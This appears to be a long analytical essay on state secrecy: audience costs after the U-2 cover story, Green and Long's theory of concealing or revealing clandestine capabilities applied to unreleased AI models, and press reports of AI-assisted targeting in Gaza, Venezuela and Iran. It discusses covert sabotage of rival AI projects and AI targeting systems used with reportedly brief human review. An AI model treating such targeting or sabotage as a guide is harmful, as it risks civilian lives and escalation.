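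A penalty can be too small to affect what leaders do. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted that Tomz had not compared the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. They ran two large randomised experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that approval was highest when the other country gave way, and that presidents can control the size of audience costs before fighting starts.

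*Two Types of Audience Costs* summarises an experiment by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger that is the closest parallel to the difference between objecting to an act and objecting to a lie about it. They argue that the public punishes a leader both for being inconsistent and for having threatened force at all. Measuring only total disapproval after an empty threat will therefore overstate how much people care about inconsistency. The same mistake is easy to make with the U-2, because someone who disapproved of Eisenhower in June 1960 may have objected to the weather story, or may have thought it reckless to fly over the Soviet Union two weeks before a summit.

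In a 2020 study described by Joseph and Malis, Rachel Myrick held a leader's actions fixed, varied whether they were secret, and found that Americans were generally less favourable to secret ones. Her result suggests that people penalise concealment separately from the act. It does not distinguish between a leader who keeps quiet and one who lies.

None of these experiments tests a late acknowledgment. The studies by Tomz, by Trager and Vavreck, and by Kertzer and Brutger apply only by analogy, since a denial, like a threat, is a public commitment. Myrick's study is more relevant because it deals with secrecy directly.

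Two other studies suggest why the penalty might differ from case to case. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in surveys that the penalty for an empty threat is much smaller when a president can point to new information that justified backing down. Eisenhower had known the truth all along, so he could not use this excuse, but a leader who learned it late could. Acharya and Grillo's *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs* models voters as comparing what they get with what they expected. A challenge to another country can raise their expectations, so that backing down disappoints them. If the same idea applies to secrets, a firm denial would lead people to expect that nothing had happened, and a disproved denial would then disappoint them more than silence would have.

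### The sceptics and their critics

Audience costs may barely exist outside surveys. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examines crises since 1945 and finds hardly any in which a leader suffered just for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders rarely make threats too clear to reinterpret. The public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech, and it worries about national honour even when no one has made a threat. Authoritarian opponents often do not understand how audience costs are supposed to make a threat credible. In the Suez crisis of 1956, a democracy made a clear threat and backed down, and the public did not punish its leader.

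They also doubt that Tomz's surveys resemble politics. A respondent who has just read a short story about a broken threat can hardly miss the inconsistency, but someone following the news might.

Kenneth Schultz had already replied to this kind of evidence. If leaders know that the public will punish empty threats, they will avoid making them, and historians will find few examples of punishment even though the fear of it shapes leaders' behaviour. Snyder and Borghard answer that some leaders do fail to carry out threats, so the consequences should be visible in those cases. Their argument is stronger as far as threats are concerned, because an effect that can't be seen even when leaders fail to carry out threats would be hard to tell from no effect.

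Their objections apply unevenly to disproved denials. The point about vagueness barely applies to the weather story, which named a purpose, a region and a technical fault. The point about surveys is also weaker, because Khrushchev made the inconsistency obvious. But the argument that people care most about policy applies fully, because Americans who thought the flights necessary had good reason to forgive the lie that protected them. Carl Vinson, a Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, whispered to Eisenhower's press secretary that the president had been right to take responsibility. Schultz's reply is also stronger here, since officials who expect to be caught will avoid lying. The CIA told the weather story because it was confident that Powers was dead.

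### Why a government may invite suspicion

Eisenhower often drew public attention when he had a secret to keep, despite the damage exposure could do. In March 1960 the CIA began organising the Cuban exiles who would land at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Over the following year, while the agency prepared them in secret, Eisenhower publicly eliminated Cuba's sugar quota and broke off diplomatic relations.

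Joseph and Malis explain this with a formal model. A leader wants some outcome abroad and can pursue it openly, secretly or both. Only the leader knows whether the open policy will work. The public sees the open policy and the outcome, and has some chance of seeing direct evidence of the secret policy, before deciding whether to punish the leader. If direct evidence usually comes out, leaders seldom act secretly, and people give them the benefit of the doubt when none appears. If it seldom comes out, a success with no visible cause looks suspicious even without direct evidence. Leaders then gain from adding an open policy as cover, even if it probably won't work.

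Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that their government is secretly trying to remove a foreign ruler. They believe the ruler has a 10% chance of falling if the government does nothing, 50% under public sanctions, 80% under covert action and 90% under both. All these numbers are invented. If the ruler falls and there were no sanctions, Bayes' rule puts the probability of covert action at

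(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%.

With sanctions in place it is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

The sanctions may have drawn attention to the ruler beforehand, but afterwards they lower the suspicion by more than 30 percentage points.

Joseph and Malis's main case is Guatemala in 1954, where the CIA helped overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz. CIA planners worried that Latin Americans would blame the United States even without proof. Washington made a show of shipping embargoes and protests through the Organization of American States, then cited them to explain his fall. Joseph and Malis report that observers at the time found this explanation convincing. They also find that open and covert American interventions during the Cold War went together when transparency was low and tended to replace each other when it was high. Their model predicts this pattern, but the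 analysis is descriptive and other explanations are possible.

The weather story was a simpler kind of cover story, which explained why strange aircraft were flying at great heights. The CIA could live with some suspicion. In April 1957, after a fatal test crash, the Chicago Daily Tribune had already called the U-2 a "Super Snooper" in a headline. An innocent explanation may leave people unsure of their suspicions, but it is of little use against a captured pilot and his film. A detailed explanation also gives a witness more to contradict, and NASA's included an emergency radio call about oxygen that Powers had never made.

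## Cold War hidden weapons and unreleased AI models: when to show an advantage

The U-2 spy plane kept working long after Soviet radar operators detected it, because for almost four years no Soviet weapon could reach it. Many other American advantages in the Cold War would have failed once the Soviets understood them, which was a good reason to hide them. But a weapon the Soviets didn't know about couldn't deter them. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied how states choose between hiding an advantage and revealing it, and AI laboratories and governments now face a similar choice.

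### A weapon that stops working when revealed

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines clandestine capabilities, meaning those that lose much of their military value if the adversary takes countermeasures, usually because they exploit a weakness the adversary could repair. The term does not cover everything a state hides. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a technique for disabling missiles through a flaw in their software may not.

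*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth after an American nuclear attack. The secrecy was a mistake, because the machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. A state with a clandestine capability has a harder choice. If it says nothing, its rival will underestimate it and may take risks it would otherwise avoid. If it announces the capability without evidence, the rival may not believe it. If it supplies the evidence, the rival can start work on a countermeasure.

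In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long expect the choice to depend on two conditions, uniqueness and responsiveness. A capability is unique if its owner could not easily replace or duplicate it. An adversary is responsive if it can develop countermeasures quickly and cheaply. States are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it, and when the adversary would struggle to respond.

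A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Green and Long's own, shows how the conditions combine. Let V be the capability's military value, c the chance that the adversary counters it once it is revealed, s the share of the lost value that a substitute would restore, and B the political gain from revealing. Revealing is worthwhile when

B > c(1 − s)V.

The table uses invented values of 90% and 20% for c, and 80% and 10% for s.

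| Capability | Adversary's ability to respond | Gain needed to justify revealing | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Strong | 81% of V | Conceal |
| Unique | Weak | 18% of V | Depends on the political gain |
| Replaceable | Strong | 18% of V | Depends on the political gain |
| Replaceable | Weak | 4% of V | Reveal |

War also has to be unlikely enough for the political gain to matter. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that earlier scholars focused on crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. Green and Long study peacetime rivalries, in which a state may spend decades trying to impress opponents and allies without ever using the weapon.

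### Evidence from the Cold War

CANOPY WING was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s that, according to East German intelligence sources, could interfere with Soviet command of military forces, including nuclear ones. The US government gave no hint of it because it had no substitute and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. This is Green and Long's clearest example of concealment. However, the evidence comes from East German spies, so if the account is accurate, the concealment eventually failed.

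The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. It published American intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. Green and Long suggest that the administration could accept the risk of exposing its interception method because the method was useful but not unique, and because the Soviet Air Defence Forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

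Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Their earlier article, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describes how it worked. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A network of underwater microphones called SOSUS could detect them from hundreds of miles away, because sound at a certain depth loses little strength over long distances. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but that was enough to direct aircraft and quiet American submarines to the area. An American submarine might then follow a Soviet one for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were following.

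American leaders kept this success secret because they feared, correctly, that the Soviets would build quieter submarines. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, told Moscow how noisy Soviet submarines were, and the American advantage began to shrink in the mid-1970s, according to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*. Owen Cote, a historian of anti-submarine warfare at MIT, dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. The Soviets also developed longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay in protected waters close to home.

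In the 1980s the US Navy became much more open and proclaimed a Maritime Strategy that emphasised hunting missile submarines in those home waters. By then it had additional ways of finding them, including sensors it could lay at short notice and ships that towed long lines of microphones. This fits the theory, since the Navy revealed more once it depended less on any single method. But Walker's ring had already given away much of what secrecy had protected, so the Navy had less to lose by revealing more, whether or not it had substitutes.

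Washington had never hidden its aims very well either. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from American statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were targets. But the Navy did conceal how good it was at finding them. Many American civilian analysts doubted the Maritime Strategy's claims, while Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow, which had the stolen documents, took the claims seriously. Those documents may well have been more persuasive to Moscow than anything the Navy could have announced.

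Green and Long also describe a way to escape the dilemma for a time, by showing what a capability can do while misleading the adversary about how it works. They think the United States did this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. The CIA learned which Western technologies Soviet spies were looking for and reportedly fed them false information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system for detecting stealth aircraft. Part of this account relies on a man who helped run the deception, and the Soviets might have failed anyway because the engineering was difficult. Holmes argues more generally that revealing and concealing are compatible, since a navy can show that it can sink ships at a certain range without publishing the missile's technical data.

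### Disclosure meant to provoke a response

Green and Long's theory treats an adversary's countermeasures as a drawback of revealing a weapon. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that provoking countermeasures can also be the purpose, if the adversary wastes money on them. The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly, knowing that Moscow spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence and would probably spend more in response. The Soviets had earlier built an expensive interceptor, the MiG-25, and a new anti-aircraft missile to counter high-flying American aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber. Most of those aircraft never entered service, and neither Soviet weapon was much use against the low-flying bombers that the United States deployed instead. The XB-70 had begun as a genuine bomber project, so the wasted Soviet spending was more a lucky side effect than a strategy.

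In 1983 and 1984, the Pentagon tested an interceptor meant to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, then announced a success. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but President Reagan had also announced the programme in a major speech, so nobody can tell how much the test contributed. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because discovery would have made other American technology look less impressive too.

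Domestic politics can also determine when a secret comes out. An American magazine reported on the stealth programme in June 1975, within a year of the first studies. Defence Secretary Harold Brown confirmed it in August 1980, during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The first stealth fighter, the F-117, became operational in 1983. In 1986 Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to use it against Libya because doing so would reveal it. The Pentagon kept it hidden until November 1988, just after that year's presidential election. Secrecy also added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber.

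Mahnken thinks states should reveal capabilities in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political reasons for a conflict already under way. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen 2024) presents a formal model in which revealing a capability during a crisis can work, for instance as a substitute for moving troops or as a check on a rival that likes taking risks. The model assumes that the rival will revise its estimate of the military balance and may then back down. A rival that suspects a bluff has less reason to do either, and in a crisis it has little time to check.

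Rivals may copy a capability as well as counter it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed this risk in a published exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). Copying can do harm even when no countermeasure exists, and the copier may be a third country that the disclosure was not meant to impress. The right-hand side of the formula would need an extra term for the chance that somebody copies the capability multiplied by the damage this would do. This term applies to replaceable capabilities too, so it makes concealment more attractive in every row of the table.

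### Unreleased models

AI laboratories keep models internal for months before releasing them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be released for months. Laboratories spend some of that time on safety testing. But a model that speeds up AI research is also more valuable to a laboratory if competitors cannot use it, so the article predicts that the gap between internal and public models will widen, and some models may never be released.

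Most of what such a model does is not clandestine in Green and Long's sense, because it still works after rivals learn about it. A mathematical proof remains true, and software the model has written still runs. The exceptions are weaknesses the model has found in other people's systems. As with CANOPY WING, the system's owner can repair a weakness once it is revealed. But a model that found one weakness can probably find more, so its developer loses less by revealing any one of them.

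Rivals may soon match a hidden model. Anthropic's Claude produced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than three months after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The problems were different, so this is only a rough guide to how far apart the two companies' models were. Still, an advantage that lasts only months is worth showing early if the laboratory wants credit for it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, list the speed at which AI capabilities spread as an open question.

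How much rivals gain from knowing that something is possible depends on what else they need. The Soviets knew about American stealth from 1975, but in 1984 the CIA judged that they would probably not deploy their own stealth aircraft until the 1990s. They knew stealth was possible but still had to do the engineering. In AI, the main thing rivals lack may often be computing power. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the field's history that deep learning will solve any problem whose success can be measured, given enough data and computation. If they are right, competitors who see a published result have reason to think that investing more in methods they already have would work. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to hide results, but they publish them anyway, presumably to impress customers, investors and recruits.

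Whether a defence exists depends on how the model is used. Software companies can repair flaws if somebody tells them in time, and AI Frontiers suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders work with a new model before attackers can get a similar one. A proof gives others nothing to defend against. If a laboratory uses a model to build better models, its rivals can only try to catch up, steal the model or stop the work.

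Theft would give a rival the capability itself. According to AI Frontiers, training a leading model cost nearly $1 billion in 2025, and Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as meeting the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. A laboratory with weak security may therefore hide a model from the public and its own government while a foreign intelligence service has a copy.

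The two cases also differ in who decides whether to reveal an advantage. Green and Long complain that very few American officials know about all of their government's secret programmes, and that some war games represent these programmes as "magic pixie dust", which participants must trust to work. Even so, the government owns the programmes and can decide to reveal them. A company decides whether to reveal an unreleased model, usually for commercial reasons, but foreign governments may react as if Washington had decided.

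### When a hidden lead looks decisive

Green and Long treat an adversary's inability to respond as a reason to reveal a capability. This makes sense for stealth aircraft or radio interception, but it could be dangerous for a capability that threatens the adversary's survival, because a government that cannot defend itself may prefer to attack before the capability is ready. When Moscow learned how well the Americans could track its submarines, it could make the submarines quieter and keep them closer to home. A rival facing a large lead in AI might not have a comparable option.

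Pruet and colleagues describe how such a lead might affect nuclear deterrence. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on underwater sensing ten times faster. Ten years of work would then bring a century of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades could become easy to find before the navy had finished deploying them. The scenario is hypothetical, but a government that relies on submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack could not safely ignore it.

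Secrecy makes this fear harder to manage. Silence helped to limit the Korean War because each government knew roughly what the other was doing. A government that suspects a hidden AI lead doesn't know how large it is and may assume the worst. But openness might not reassure a rival, which would have an even stronger motive to act if it knew for certain that it was about to become defenceless. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The stronger side may promise not to exploit its future power, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is strong enough to break it.

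Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would accept a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival could come to dominate everyone else or might lose control of its system. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, each state should hold back from the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

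The arrangement requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time. Nuclear missiles have to be built, tested and deployed, which gives spies and satellites something to look for. Outsiders learned about the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within weeks of the start of its training, but only because OpenAI published the result. A government that waits for visible effects may act too late, but relying on rumours could lead it to attack a project that was never close to being dangerous. Covert sabotage also will not deter a laboratory that mistakes it for an ordinary technical fault.

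The feared advantage may also be impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every area of power indefinitely. To get it, a country would have to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, and several analysts the paper cites doubt that AI could achieve this. If they are right, a state that attacked data centres would risk nuclear war to prevent an advantage its rival could never have gained. Analysts also disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. But their argument requires only that a rival believe the advantage is real.

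### Showing benign intent

Patell and Guest propose that the United States should try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They see two main ways to do this. Costly signals are actions that would hurt a government with aggressive plans, such as a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. Foreclosure guarantees would make the aggression very difficult or impossible.

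They think the United States could start now on measures such as diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and changing the rules for war powers, personnel and the government's internal use of AI. They also consider hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. More speculative ideas, some of which depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, include escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically.

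Promises are the weakest of these. An aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them once it had the advantage. A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful. The government's intentions could also change if new leaders took office or power changed the existing ones. The government can't rely on audience costs either, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

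Patell and Guest accept that the United States would struggle to prove its restraint to a rival that was certain of an American advantage. They argue that real governments will be much less certain, so weaker proof would suffice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would attack if it saw more than an 8% chance that the United States would destroy it as a state. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and sees a 40% chance that it would use the advantage this way, the United States has to reduce that 40% to 8%. If the rival instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, the overall risk starts at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. Reducing the 40% to 32% would then be enough.

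By the same arithmetic, the reassurance would be fragile. One impressive demonstration could convince the rival that the advantage is possible and that America is about to get it, which would raise the required change in its view of American intentions from 8 percentage points to 32. Publishing a breakthrough to deter or impress a rival may therefore undo years of diplomacy.

Most of the proposed measures would bind the American government, but private companies develop the models. Patell and Guest reply that the government can buy the companies' technology and may become more closely involved with them. They add that rivals may not distinguish between the government and the companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. A rival that thinks this way will judge American restraint partly by what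 the companies do, including how much they hide.

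## AI targeting in Gaza, Venezuela and Iran: visible strikes, unconfirmed systems

A government can hide how it chose the targets of an air campaign even when the strikes are visible to everyone. Journalists reported that AI had helped in Israel's war in Gaza and in the American operations in Venezuela and Iran. Officials confirmed some of these reports, denied others and declined to discuss the rest. Some analysts have tried to infer from the number of strikes what software was used.

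### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) boasted about AI targeting before the Gaza war. DefenseMirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* quotes Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, as saying that a targeting directorate produced 100 new targets a day during fighting in Gaza in 2021. The IDF attacked half of them. Kohavi said the IDF had previously produced 50 targets a year. He credited AI, but the directorate also had hundreds of officers and soldiers, so these numbers do not show how much the software contributed.

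The software was Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel". In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (published June 2024, last updated October 2026), the IDF says that the Gospel combines information from many datasets and suggests physical objects that may have links to an armed group, and that an analyst then examines each suggestion. According to press reports discussed in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the output also includes an estimate of likely civilian casualties.

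Israel began bombing Gaza after Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By November 10 the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that the military had used the Gospel, an AI system, to refill its list of targets.

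A second system, Lavender, deals with people instead of objects. Abraham (2024) revealed it in *'Lavender'*, an article in +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. The article was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They also described a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked the people Lavender had marked so that the air force could bomb them after they entered their family homes. The IDF rejects much of this account.

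| Question | Abraham's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible strikes | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
| How carefully did people check? | Often for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | An analyst must assess the intelligence and an authorised officer must approve the target |
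| How often was it wrong? | In about 10% of cases | No figure, but the tools reduce the risk of errors |
| Who decided to strike? | Officers who often acted as a "rubber stamp" | A commander, after assessing each strike individually |

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. An officer working through a long list can spend only 20 seconds on an independent check that the rules require. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long reviews took and how many suggestions analysts rejected, but its account includes neither figure.

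If the error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700, but nobody outside the military knows how many of those the air force attacked. The rate is also hard to interpret because the officers counted people with only a loose connection to a militant group as errors, and deciding which connections are too loose is partly a legal judgement.

### What later reports added

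The National's *Data-driven deaths* (July 2025) reported that Israeli target officers were apparently content to act on an 80% probability. This can fit the earlier figure. If the system's scores were accurate and the people above an 80% threshold had scores spread evenly up to 100%, about 10% of them would be wrongly identified.

The documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026. Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that intelligence officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked mobile phones. They said the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone would be enough to trigger a strike. Abraham, who directed the film with Rachel Szor, said the number of expected civilian deaths could reach 500.

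The film rests on interviews with 24 soldiers, compared with the six officers of 2024. It is not fully independent evidence, because Abraham led both projects and the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, according to their statement in +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026).

The IDF answered the next day that it "categorically rejects" the allegations, and that nobody can verify whether the anonymous speakers even served in the military. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that three weeks later the IDF specifically denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or letting AI select targets. It is fair to say that outsiders cannot verify the speakers' service, but the IDF has its own records of who approved which strike and has not released them.

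The IDF acknowledges that both systems exist and that its analysts use them, but how it used them to choose targets is still disputed. The effect of the bombing is now largely undisputed. Ben Daniel notes that in January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000, after routinely disputing such figures during the fighting.

### Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, American special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation. According to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro*, which relayed the report, the military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company whose software the Defense Department uses widely.

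Two sources confirmed to the news site Axios that Claude was involved in the Maduro raid. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, February 13, 2026) reports that the military used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not find out what Claude did, so the reports do not show that it chose targets or guided the soldiers. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

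Anthropic said it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude or any other AI model in a specific operation. The Pentagon, the White House and Palantir did not immediately respond to questions, according to Tech Digest. A senior administration official then complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, which suggested that the company "might not approve if it was". In making the complaint, the official did not say whether the software was used. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

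The evidence for Claude's role in Venezuela consists of anonymous statements to reporters. Outsiders could not infer its use from the raid itself, because a single operation has no tempo to analyze. But Axios reported that Claude was the only model from a leading AI company then available on the military's classified systems, so if soldiers used such a model there, it was almost certainly Claude.

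### Iran

The American military was much more open about Iran. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Within a week, Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, said that AI helped with the initial screening of incoming data and left analysts free to verify it, according to a report reprinted in Jewish World Review.

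On March 11 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, released a video about the campaign. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that he credited "advanced AI tools" with cutting work that once took hours or days to seconds. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and he did not name any system. A day later the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave some of the missing detail at a Palantir conference, where he explained the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It combines radar signals, drone imagery and other data on one screen, where a commander can identify a target, choose a weapon and order the strike.

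Officials said less about the language model inside Maven, though press reports again pointed to Claude. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. The government had just moved to cut ties with Anthropic. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the company had refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "Supply Chain Risk". The Soufan Center (2026) notes that Central Command used Claude for its strike on Tehran hours later.

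Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, later said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor for classified systems. This nearly identified Anthropic, which had been the first leading AI company on those systems. Few informed observers doubted Claude's role by then, so the lack of official confirmation resembled implausible deniability, although no official had denied anything. In June a senior Pentagon official named a model used in the strikes, but it was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

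Claude was part of Maven, but its importance to the system is unclear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that it was an add-on. Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before large language models existed. On this view, Claude helps the other parts of the system work together and makes it easier to use, but does not recommend targets. CSIS, by contrast, cites an unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Both accounts could be right, because a better interface can save a lot of time without recommending targets.

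### What the number of strikes can show

CSIS treats the first day in Iran as a measure of what Maven can do, calling 1,000 targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports a more modest comparison from Cooper, who described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he meant targets per day, American forces had already managed more than 500 without Maven, and the increase was about twofold.

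Even a large increase could have other causes. Suppose a military takes P targets a day from lists it prepared before the war, and has N analysts who each work h hours a day and spend r hours on each new target. The number of targets available each day is

P + Nh/r.

In a hypothetical case, 100 analysts each work 8 hours a day and need 8 hours per target, so they produce 100 targets a day. The military could reach 400 by adding 300 analysts, or by taking another 300 targets a day from old lists. It could also cut the time per target to 2 hours, either by giving the analysts better software or by telling them to check less. If there were enough aircraft and bombs to strike every target, an outside observer would count 400 strikes a day in each case.

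In Gaza, prepared lists cannot explain most of the strikes. If the account of the cabinet meeting is accurate, the army had fewer than 5,000 approved targets at the start but attacked about 400 a day for the following month, so people or software must have been producing new ones quickly. Extra staff may have helped, since the targeting directorate already had hundreds of people in 2021.

Looser rules are a more serious alternative to the AI explanation. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, which 26 people could finish in one working day. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours. Cutting the review time from an hour to 20 seconds would therefore make this step 180 times faster without new software. Abraham had named several causes in an earlier investigation, in November 2023, including the army's wider authorisation to bomb non-military targets, its looser limits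 on expected civilian casualties, and its use of AI to generate more targets.

Ben Daniel, who regards the campaign as genocide, makes the strongest case that AI was indispensable. The argument is that Israel's leaders wanted destruction on a scale that the army's procedures could not sustain, and the software made it possible by supplying enough individual targets. This is persuasive for Lavender, because a permissive rule is of little use to an officer who has no names to approve. But it does not establish what share of the total was due to AI. If software halves the time per target and looser rules halve it again, output quadruples, and there is no neat way to divide the increase between them.

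The first day in Iran is weaker evidence. According to Defense One, American planners build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places not to strike, and then turn it into a war plan, so much of the work behind the first 1,000 strikes could have been finished before the war. The later pace is more informative. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or over 300 a day after the first. But the Pentagon had had years to study Iran, and old lists could have lasted for weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper was telling officials that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", so Maven had evidently not given the military an unlimited supply of targets worth striking.

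A steady rate of strikes can also hide the use of AI. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. CSIS cites this comparison, but it may not hold in combat. If it does, a military could adopt the software, reassign 99% of its targeting staff and keep striking at the same rate without outsiders noticing.

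To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need staffing records, the date each target was first listed, and the time people spent reviewing it. Only insiders have that information. Without leaks or official statements, even a very fast campaign would give outsiders reason to suspect AI but little idea of what it had done.

### What militaries gain by saying a little

Partial acknowledgment lets a military show off an advantage without explaining how it works. Cooper's boast that American leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react may have been meant for other adversaries as well as Iran. It did not reveal Maven's data sources or how to mislead the system, and speed is still useful after a rival learns about it.

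The Pentagon also has domestic reasons to claim credit for its use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. But commanders did not always credit AI. In *Statement for the Record*, which described the campaign to the Senate in May, Cooper (2026) praised cheap attack drones and cooperation with regional air defences in the passages on wartime innovation.

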